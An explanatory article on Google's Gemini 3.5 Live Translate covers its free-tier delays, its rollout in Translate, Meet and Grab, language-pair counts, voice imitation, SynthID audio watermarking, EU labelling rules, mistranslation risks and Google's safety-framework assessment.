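*Gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview started having long audio and text translation delays* describes a problem that began on Google's free tier on 25 August 2026. Developers who had been translating lectures and sermons for weeks found that translations sometimes arrived more than a minute late, or stopped while the speaker was still talking. They couldn't reproduce the problem using a paid key with the same application, audio, network and settings, which suggests that the fault was in the free tier.

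Since only the key changed, the cause was probably on Google's side, perhaps a shortage of capacity for free users. The developers asked Google to confirm this but got no answer in the thread. They moved all their sessions to the paid tier.

The delay was hard to detect because the connection stayed open and the server sent no error. To catch such a stall, developers have to build their own check, such as an alarm for when speech keeps coming in but no translation arrives for 15 seconds. General uptime figures are unlikely to help. Opper lists 98.86% uptime over 30 days (about eight hours of downtime) for its route to the model, but the figure comes from the provider's official status feed, which might never show a stall that affects only free users and produces no error.

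### Preview or general availability

Google is also inconsistent about whether the model is a finished product. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page lists Gemini 3.5 Live Translate under "General Availability", the usual term for a product ready for normal business use. The developer and cloud documentation both list it as a preview, and its model code still ends in "preview".

Developers have seen the service change, as its preview label suggests. The server began accepting session resumption at some point within a 12-day period, and in July Google moved the model's temporary keys to a different version of its API. Developers who build on the model will probably need to retest their services regularly, because settings may start or stop working from one month to the next.

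## Use in Google Translate, Google Meet and Grab

Google added Gemini 3.5 Live Translate to its Translate app in June 2026 and to the general release of Google Meet in October. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, tested the model for phone calls. Gemini 4 Live Translate began replacing it in both Google products on 2 December, just under six months after the earlier model's release in Translate and about six weeks after its general release in Meet. Neither Google nor Grab appears to have published usage figures for the earlier model or a study of its users.

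### Google Translate

The Translate app had live speech translation six months before the June model. The December 2025 beta that Xu and Sainath announced was for people with headphones and an Android phone in the United States, Mexico or India. Its continuous listening mode translated all the speech around the user into one language, and its conversation mode switched between two languages depending on who was speaking.

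The conversation mode was only partly simultaneous. In Google's example, an English speaker talks to a Hindi speaker and hears the English translation through headphones in real time. The phone plays the Hindi translation aloud only after the English speaker has finished. Google doesn't explain this choice, but Hindi audio played over the English speaker would be hard to follow, and the phone's microphone might pick it up.

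On 9 June 2026, Google began releasing Gemini 3.5 Live Translate worldwide in the Google Translate app on Android and iOS, with support for any headphones. The release made live translation available to more people but did not change the advertised coverage, which was already more than 70 languages.

Android users also began to receive a "listening mode", which plays the translation through the phone's earpiece, so the user holds the phone to one ear as in an ordinary call. Google's example is a tourist following a guided tour in Spanish. The mode suits listening better than conversation, because the other person cannot hear the earpiece.

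On 2 September, Google also brought listening mode to the iPhone and let Android users keep a translation running in the background while they used another app, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google's got two big new upgrades for Translate on Android and iOS*. Someone checking into a hotel, for example, could look up the booking without interrupting the translation.

Later that month the app gained an offline version for Pixel 9 and newer phones. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Google Translate is getting a major offline upgrade* that it translates between English and ten other languages, including German, Hindi and Japanese. The offline version almost certainly uses a different, smaller model, because developers and apps reach Gemini 3.5 Live Translate through Google's servers.

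### Google Meet before the June model

Speech translation in Meet began as a beta in May 2025. Android Authority reported that it covered only English and Spanish at first. It worked only in the web version of Meet, and one person in the call had to subscribe to Google AI Pro or Ultra, Google's paid AI plans for consumers, according to 9to5Google.

Businesses tested Meet's translation feature in a limited programme before its general release. On 7 January 2026, Google gave these businesses' administrators a setting, on by default, to control the feature (Google, 2026). Everyone in a meeting could see when translation was running. Participants could not make Meet translate another person's speech or play translations to someone who didn't want them.

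The general release began on 27 January and translated between English and Spanish, French, German, Portuguese or Italian (Google, 2026). Business customers needed a middle or upper Workspace plan, such as Business Standard or Enterprise Plus. On 8 April, Google began extending the feature to Android phones and iPhones, with the same languages (Google, 2026).

Meet could translate only one language pair at a time in each meeting. If the participants spoke German, Spanish and English, it could translate between English and German or between English and Spanish, but not both. It offered no translation between German and Spanish. To change the pair, someone had to turn translation off for the whole meeting and then turn it back on.

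Google's labels were inconsistent here too. Google declared the feature generally available in January, but its help page *Learn about Speech Translation* still described it as a beta in March. By August, Google had removed that label and added a limit of 90 minutes per meeting to the page. The page still gave a phone as an example of an unsupported device, four months after the mobile release began.

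The same page advises people to wait for a translation symbol on the speaker's tile to disappear before they reply. If everyone follows this advice, people still take turns speaking, even with simultaneous translation. The translation starts sooner than it would in a turn-based system, but the listener still has to wait for it to finish. Google wrote the advice for the older Meet model, but it also makes sense for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, since a word that reverses the meaning, such as "not", may come late in the translation. GeekRadar similarly advises people using the newer model in the Translate app to wait for the last phrase before answering, even if the first one came almost immediately.

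### The October release

After the private preview for selected business customers, Google began the wider release in Meet on 22 October with 63 languages, fewer than the 70 or more it had promised in June. Google (2026) says the feature uses Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The rollout continued into early November, according to *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* (Steele, 2026).

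Google doesn't explain why Meet supports fewer languages than the model does. The model may have translated some of them too poorly in testing. Meet also shows translated captions that match the audio, so Google may have left out languages for which it couldn't provide both.

Participants now turn on translation for themselves, and Meet translates each speaker into every listener's preferred language. Participants can also list other languages they understand, which Meet doesn't translate for them. For example, a German speaker who lists English hears English-speaking colleagues directly and everyone else in German.

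Meet also detects the spoken language automatically, whereas participants in the older version chose it from a menu. Automatic detection is more convenient, especially for people who switch languages, but Google lists language detection among the June model's weaknesses. If the model mistakes someone's language for one that the listener has listed, Meet might leave the speech untranslated. A menu avoids this mistake if people set it correctly.

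Access depends mainly on who organises the meeting. If the organiser has an eligible plan, everyone can use translation, including guests from other companies. In a direct call between two people, either person's plan is enough. Steele lists these plans:

- Google AI Pro and Ultra for consumers
- Business Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus, and Frontline Plus for organisations
- AI Expanded Access and AI Ultra Access for Workspace customers
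- Google AI Pro for Education for schools

Translation runs for up to 90 minutes per meeting on the base Workspace plans and Google AI Pro, and up to eight hours on AI Expanded Access, AI Ultra Access and Google AI Ultra. A developer's connection lasts roughly ten minutes, so for longer meetings Meet must reconnect repeatedly or use the model in some other way. Google hasn't published measurements of how the voice or the delay changes over eight hours.

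Meet doesn't offer speech translation in:

- live streams and meeting recordings
- meetings with client-side encryption, where the customer holds the encryption keys
- calls that people join by telephone or from another company's meeting system
- meetings that use adaptive audio, which combines the microphones and speakers of several laptops in one room

Meet can't translate encrypted meetings if Google's servers can't decrypt the audio. People using Google's conference-room hardware can hear translations of remote speakers, but Meet doesn't translate what people in the room say.

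Google doesn't give a reason for this restriction, which the older version also had. The likely reason is that several people share one microphone, and the June model may keep using one person's voice when speakers change quickly. Meet also lets each person decide whether it translates their speech, which would be hard to arrange for a whole room. If four colleagues in Munich share a room with such hardware and a fifth joins from Madrid, the fifth hears no translation of the others.

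Regional and age restrictions also apply. In August, Google's help page listed being under 18 as a reason Meet might not translate someone. A school with an eligible plan may therefore find that the feature doesn't work for most of its pupils.

Gemini 4 Live Translate soon began replacing the model in Meet. McNeal reported on 2 December that Google AI subscribers were getting the new model, while business customers would wait a little longer. ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026) also gives 2 December as the start of the rollout. Some business customers had received the June model only a month before, and many are probably still using it.

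### Counting language pairs

The number of pairs Meet offers grew enormously in October, because the new version can translate between any two of its languages.

| Meet release | Devices | Language pairs | Pairs usable in one meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Computers | 1 | 1 |
| January 2026 | Computers | 5 | 1 |
| April 2026 | Computers and phones | 5 | 1 |
| October 2026 | Computers and phones | 1,953 | Any combination |

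For n languages, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

if both directions count as one pair. For 70 languages this gives the 2,415 pairs behind Google's "2000+". The 63 languages in Meet make 63 × 62 ÷ 2 = 1,953, slightly less than Google promised. It would take 64 languages to pass 2,000.

A count like this doesn't measure how well the model translates any of the pairs. In the older Meet model, each pair needed its own training data, so Google had to work on each pair before adding it. A model that can understand and speak all 63 languages offers every pair automatically. Adding one more language would add 63 pairs at once, even if nobody had tested them.

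Weak languages also affect many pairs. Suppose the model handles 53 of the 63 languages well and the other ten badly. The 53 good languages form 53 × 52 ÷ 2 = 1,378 pairs. The total of 1,953 would still include the other 575 pairs (29%), each of which has at least one weak language.

Google's published evaluation covers only 12 language pairs, so at least 1,941 of Meet's pairs have no published score. Good results on pairs that include English wouldn't show that the model translates well between other languages. For example, German and French both distinguish a formal "you" from an informal one, but English doesn't. A translation from German into French should keep the difference between "Sie" and "du", and a test from German into English can't show whether the model does this.

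The count of 1,953 language pairs also doesn't reflect how often each pair is used. Only 62 of them include English, but those 62 may account for most of the translation in international companies. For a team that always has an English speaker in the meeting, the relevant increase is from five pairs to 62. The other 1,891 pairs matter to people who previously had to use English or do without Meet's speech translation.

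### Grab's pickup calls

Grab's test involved calls between drivers and travellers trying to find each other. Google's launch announcement says that these users make more than 10 million voice calls a month through Grab. Grab's *Live Voice Translations* (2026), published on 3 July, confirms that this figure covers all such calls, not just translated ones. It says "many" are between people without a common language, but doesn't give a share or say how many calls were part of the test.

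Grab had already tried other models and found that they were often slow, covered too few Southeast Asian languages and sounded flat or unnatural. Grab called Gemini 3.5 Live Translate "promising" because of its short delay, range of languages and more natural speech.

Grab still had to build a good deal around the model:

- It loads the necessary software before the conversation starts, which shortens the wait for the first translation.
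- A filter removes silence and background noise so that the system processes only speech.
- A playback manager discards old or delayed audio and changes the speed of the rest to keep up with the call.
- Either person can interrupt without waiting for the other to finish.
- The call screen shows a live transcript.

Grab uses a noise filter even though Google advertises the model as able to cope with loud environments. Grab may have found that this wasn't enough for a roadside call, or it may have wanted to save money by not processing silence. At Google's list prices, a two-way call costs about seven cents a minute if both translation sessions run throughout, so ten million one-minute calls a month would cost about $735,000.

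The playback manager keeps translations from falling further behind the speaker. Discarding audio to catch up is riskier than playing it faster. If a passenger says "I'm not at the main entrance" and the driver doesn't hear "not", the driver will go to the wrong place. The transcript may help a passenger who misses something, but a driver can't safely read it while driving.

Interruptions involve a similar trade-off. Grab removed turn-taking to make calls feel natural, while Google tells Meet users to wait for the translation to end. Being able to say "Stop, I can see you" immediately is probably worth some confusion on a short call, but it might not be in a contract negotiation.

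Grab also values automatic language detection, because its customers often mix languages such as Malay, English and Chinese in one conversation. Google warns that rapid switches between languages can confuse the June model. A trial with real calls could show how often this happens, but Grab reports no error rates, delays or results by language.

In July, Grab said the integration was "starting to work seamlessly" and that it aimed to release a first version in the second half of 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced a launch or further results since.

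### Customer reviews and usage figures

Google's launch announcement also mentions positive feedback from CJ ENM, a South Korean entertainment company, and LiveKit, which provides software for live audio and video. Google chose this feedback to promote the model, so it is unlikely to include companies that tried the model and gave up. LiveKit also has a commercial interest in the model's success, because it helps developers build translation apps that use the model. The praise is evidence that some companies found the model worth trying, but it can't show how often the model works well or whether it is better than its competitors.

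Google says in the same announcement that its products translate more than a trillion words a month for billions of users. That figure covers all of Google's translation, including text, so it doesn't show how many people use live speech translation, which languages they choose or whether they come back after trying it.

Google probably has some of this information. Meet's translation settings include thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the company could publish ratings by language pair. Ratings wouldn't reflect mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a wrong date that sounded plausible. Grab could measure results more directly by checking whether the driver and passenger met. It could offer translation on a random half of calls between people without a common language, then compare cancellations and time until pickup between the two halves.

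## Voice imitation, watermarking and risk assessment

A live translator can generate statements in a person's voice that the person never made. It can also make mistakes that the listener cannot check, and it processes the speech of people who may not have agreed to it. Google watermarks the translated audio, offers transcripts and gives people some control in Meet, but it has published little evidence of how well these safeguards work.

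### Words the speaker never said

Google says that the translated speech preserves the speaker's "intonation, pacing and pitch", which mostly describe how someone delivers a sentence. In its developer guide, Google also uses the term "voice replication", meaning that the translation resembles the speaker's own voice, and warns that the replication can be inconsistent. Google hasn't published a similarity score for the June model, so it is unclear how easily a listener could mistake the translation for the real person.

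Voice imitation can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a tenant says "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag nicht unterschrieben" ("I didn't sign the contract yesterday"), the model misses "nicht", and the landlady records the call. She now has a recording of something like the tenant's voice saying "I signed the contract yesterday".

Voice imitation can also enable deliberate fraud. In one well-known case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000. A translator that copies the voice it hears is a poor tool for this, because the caller would already have to sound like the chief executive. It could still help criminals talk to victims whose languages they don't speak.

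Google's first direct translation model, Translatotron, was easier to misuse because it took the voice from a separate network called a speaker encoder. Anyone who gave that network a clip of another person speaking could get the translation in that person's voice. Jia and Tadmor Ramanovich (2021) acknowledged in *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation* that people could use this to fake speech with any content.

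Google's researchers gave Translatotron 2 a single encoder for both the words and the voice. Because both came from the same recording, users couldn't tell the model to speak in someone else's voice. The researchers also joined training examples in pairs, so that the model learned to preserve each speaker's own voice when a recording had two speakers.

This restriction prevents someone from combining one person's words with another person's voice. But someone could still play a recording of a politician into the system and get a translation in the politician's voice. The restriction also applied only to the finished model, and the speech synthesiser that produced the training examples still had a separate speaker encoder.

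Google hasn't said whether it built a similar restriction into Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The Live API gives some of the same protection, since its documented translation settings have no option for a separate voice recording. The model can still mix up voices when people speak in quick succession.

People usually know that the speech is synthetic because they turned translation on themselves, and Meet shows a symbol on the speaker's tile. Developers of other apps have to add their own notice because Google's guide doesn't describe a setting for one. Someone who receives a clip later may not see any notice. Tech Times' *Google Gemini Live Translate Keeps Your Voice While Speaking Another Language* (2026) points out that a watermark doesn't stop anyone from replaying translated speech out of context.

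### How SynthID marks and detects audio

Google says it adds SynthID, its inaudible watermark, to all audio that its models generate. According to Google DeepMind, SynthID for its music model, Lyria, converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, adds the watermark there and converts the result back into sound. A detector can later scan a recording for the watermark. ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company that has adopted SynthID, reports that the watermark doesn't delay the first piece of audio, which also matters for live translation.

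Google opened its detection website, synthid.com, to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). They can also upload a clip to Gemini, Search or Chrome (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*).

According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), the detector's website accepts six audio formats, including MP3 and WAV, and flags the segments that carry a watermark. This should help identify the translated parts of a recorded conversation in which real and translated speech alternate.

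A positive result doesn't show whether a translation is accurate, because right and wrong translations carry the same watermark. If the landlady's recording tests positive, the tenant can show that AI probably produced it, but needs the German original to show what the landlady said. The watermark could also cast doubt on a person's real words, because anything the model repeats under the echo setting presumably carries it too.

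A negative result is weaker evidence. At its opening, the website recognised watermarks from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Heavy editing or compression can also hide a watermark from the detector. Suppose a journalist checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are synthetic. If 60 of the synthetic clips carry SynthID and the detector finds 90% of those, it flags 54 clips and misses 46 synthetic ones. Ignoring false alarms, the share of synthetic clips among those with a negative result is

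46 ÷ (1,000 − 54) ≈ 5%

The check has only halved the journalist's uncertainty, from 10% to 5%. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. Rijo found no accuracy figures in the website's documents. Google's researchers have reported that one version of SynthID detects 99.72% of marked files, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones, but that version marks images rather than audio.

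### How well audio watermarks survive

Google DeepMind says SynthID's audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes. ElevenLabs also reports a high detection rate after cropping and other common changes. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success, so research on audio watermarks in general is a useful check on their claims.

That research supports part of the claim. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that when software adds a watermark to finished audio, as SynthID does, detectors find it almost perfectly in unaltered speech. These watermarks also survive cropping and any compression that keeps the sound wave close to the original.

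Loud noise is a bigger problem for watermarks. *SSTMark* (2026) tested watermarks with noise at 5 and 0 decibels, where 0 normally means that the noise is as strong as the speech, and found that several existing ones became much harder to detect. The researchers had set the detection thresholds beforehand so that the detectors wrongly flagged 1% or 0.1% of clean, unmarked speech.

SSTMark held up well because it hides the watermark in the choice of words, which noise doesn't change. This method would hardly suit a translator, which has to choose words for accuracy. The method also needs fairly long texts, and people often speak in short sentences.

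Neural codecs are the most serious problem for watermarks in these studies. A neural codec reduces speech to a compact description, and a network later generates new sound from it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that this can discard faint watermark traces that would survive ordinary noise, filtering, reverberation and compression.

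Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, cite research in which existing watermarks failed after neural codecs or noise-removal software processed the speech. Both are now common in audio storage and transmission. A recording of a translated call could therefore lose its watermark without anyone trying to remove it.

Newer watermarks are more robust. Chernin and Fetaya's own design survives more of this processing with similar sound quality. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark against certain codecs also made it more robust against others. Google may have made similar improvements to SynthID, but it hasn't published results showing this for translated speech.

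Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and re-recording it adds both noise and room echo. Some watermarks can withstand either one alone, but that doesn't show how well SynthID withstands the two together.

### The legal duty to mark synthetic audio

The European Union now requires this kind of watermarking. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it.

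Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) explains that the duty has applied to systems new to the EU market since 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate came out in June, so the later deadline applied to it. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that the duty was now in force, including for audio. Google released the model's successor that same day, so the successor had no grace period.

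Ball criticises the law for requiring a mark that only machines can read. Someone who receives a clip from a friend learns nothing from the watermark unless they suspect something and check. Other labelling duties also began on 2 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that these duties require companies that make or use AI to label content that looks authentic but isn't.

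### Mistranslations that nobody can check

Most people use a translator because they don't understand the other language, so they can't tell whether the translation is right. In a medical or legal conversation, one wrong word can lead to the wrong treatment or a false statement. Google DeepMind's model cards for the June model report no error rates for medical or legal conversations, and Google's published quality scores don't measure how much harm an error could cause.

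The main safeguard is the optional transcript. For example, when a German-speaking patient describes his medicines to an English-speaking doctor, the app can show transcripts of both the source speech and the translation.

| What goes wrong | Source transcript | Translated transcript | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mishears "fünfzehn" (fifteen) as "fünfzig" (fifty) | Probably wrong | Wrong | The patient |
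| The model hears "nicht" (not) but leaves it out of the translation | Right | Wrong | Only someone who reads both languages |
| The audio cuts off the last word | Right | Right | The doctor, by comparing the text with the audio |
| The model labels German as Dutch but translates correctly | Wrong | Right | The patient, who may raise a false alarm |

The transcripts help least with the second error, where each one looks fine to the person who can read it. A correct source transcript also doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the model works from the audio and may not use the transcript.

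Even a low error rate adds up over a long conversation. If a consultation contains 30 critical facts and the model gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one critical error is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The doctor can reduce this risk by asking the patient to repeat the instructions in his own words. The model then translates his answer back, and a wrong dose should become obvious unless a second error hides it. If this catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of an undetected one falls to

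1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

These rates are made up, and real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages. The products in Ding's study fell furthest behind human interpreters in an unscripted interview. A medical history is also unscripted, but a doctor, unlike most conference audiences, can interrupt to ask a question.

A 2024 US health department rule requires federally funded health providers to have a qualified human translator review machine-translated text when accuracy is essential. Live speech translation can't be reviewed this way before the patient hears it. In criminal cases, EU Directive 2010/64 gives suspects who don't speak the language of the proceedings a right to interpretation good enough to safeguard a fair hearing. Google's published results don't show whether the June model would meet that standard.

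In its launch post, Google suggests using the model for calls, meetings, lessons and broadcasts, and doesn't mention hospitals or courts. But the Translate app is free and already on many phones, so hospital staff may well use it when no interpreter is available. In an emergency, an imperfect translation may be better than none.

### Other people's voices

The model often processes the voice of someone other than the person who turned translation on. For example, a tourist using listening mode sends a tour guide's speech to Google's servers, and the guide may think the tourist is on the phone. The model may then imitate the guide's voice without the guide hearing it.

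Meet has the clearest safeguard, because each participant can decide whether Meet translates their speech. The Translate app leaves it to the user to ask other speakers for permission. In other apps, the protection depends on the developer, who may be using the Live API's free tier, where Google uses the content to improve its products. A church that translates its services through the free tier would share with Google the voices of the preacher and any members of the congregation who speak.

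Google hasn't published a study of whether people notice that translation is running or understand what happens to their voice. Checking a suspicious clip on the SynthID website requires uploading someone's voice. According to Rijo, the site deletes the file after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

### The argument from more capable models

Google didn't run a full evaluation of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate for the most severe risks. It relied on tests of more capable models instead.

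The tests look for Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as levels of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant harm. The framework covers four areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
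- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour
- AI research, together with misalignment, in which a model might undermine human control

To reach the manipulation level, a model would have to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google describes this level as exploratory.

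Google changed its argument between the June card and the August revision.

| | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for comparison | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think mode | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Levels they had not reached | Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| What Google says about Live Translate | Less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new abilities relevant to these levels, and no material increase in performance |
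| Conclusion | Unlikely to reach a Critical level | Unlikely to reach a Critical level |
| Safety testing mentioned | Automated and human evaluation | The same, plus red teaming |

(In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly.)

The argument is convincing for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These risks depend on expert knowledge, long reasoning and often tool use, and the translator gives users no way to ask a question or run a program. If a chemist describes an experiment in German, the translator gives the same description in English. Google also assessed the base model, Gemini 3 Pro, under the framework, according to a Google DeepMind report.

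But the June wording leaves a gap. A model can be less capable overall and still be better at one particular thing. The argument works only if

ability of Live Translate in area i ≤ ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro in area i

for every area i that matters. Speaking in an imitated voice is an obvious candidate for an exception, since Gemini 3 Pro can't produce speech at all.

The August wording is better because it addresses the relevant abilities instead of general capability, and it follows the framework more closely. Under the framework, a later version of a model needs a new full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google considers modality, such as text or speech, when it compares versions, so it may have considered the voice output, but neither card describes what Google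 tested or found.

Fortune reported a similar concern about an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankson, an AI governance expert, warned that this could leave out models adapted for special purposes, which can behave very differently from the base model. Live Translate is a strong example, as it has a new kind of output and a much narrower task. The narrow task probably reduces most severe risks, but the new output adds risks that a text model doesn't have.

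Voice imitation matters most for the risk of manipulation. A familiar voice can be persuasive, and the model could let one person reach victims in more than 70 languages. But the persuasion would still come from the speaker, because the model is supposed to translate the message, not improve it. I think the model is unlikely to reach Google's Critical level for manipulation. A test could measure whether people trust a translated caller more when the voice sounds natural.

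Google has released newer models since August, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. These releases don't weaken the argument, because a stronger model doesn't make the June model more dangerous. A change to the translator, such as access to tools, would be a reason to reassess its risk.

### Risks outside the framework

The framework covers only severe and significant risks in its four areas, and Google leaves other risks to its general safety practices. A fake recording of one tenant or a wrong dose for one patient would fall under those practices. Both cards mention safety evaluations but give no results, and they refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which does not generate speech, for risks and mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports some automated safety results, but these compare that model with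 Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI has published voice-specific safety tests of its GPT-Live models, using both difficult artificial prompts and data from real use. On the artificial prompts, the new models did as well as or better than OpenAI's older voice models. OpenAI cautions that good results on these prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which are longer and more ambiguous.

Google couldn't reuse these tests unchanged, because a translator and an assistant should respond differently to harmful speech. An assistant should refuse to produce a threat, but if a witness repeats a threat made against her, a translator should translate it exactly, because softening it would change her evidence. Google DeepMind says in the June card that people checked whether the final model follows its safety policies, but it doesn't explain how those policies apply to speech that the model is only supposed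 to translate.
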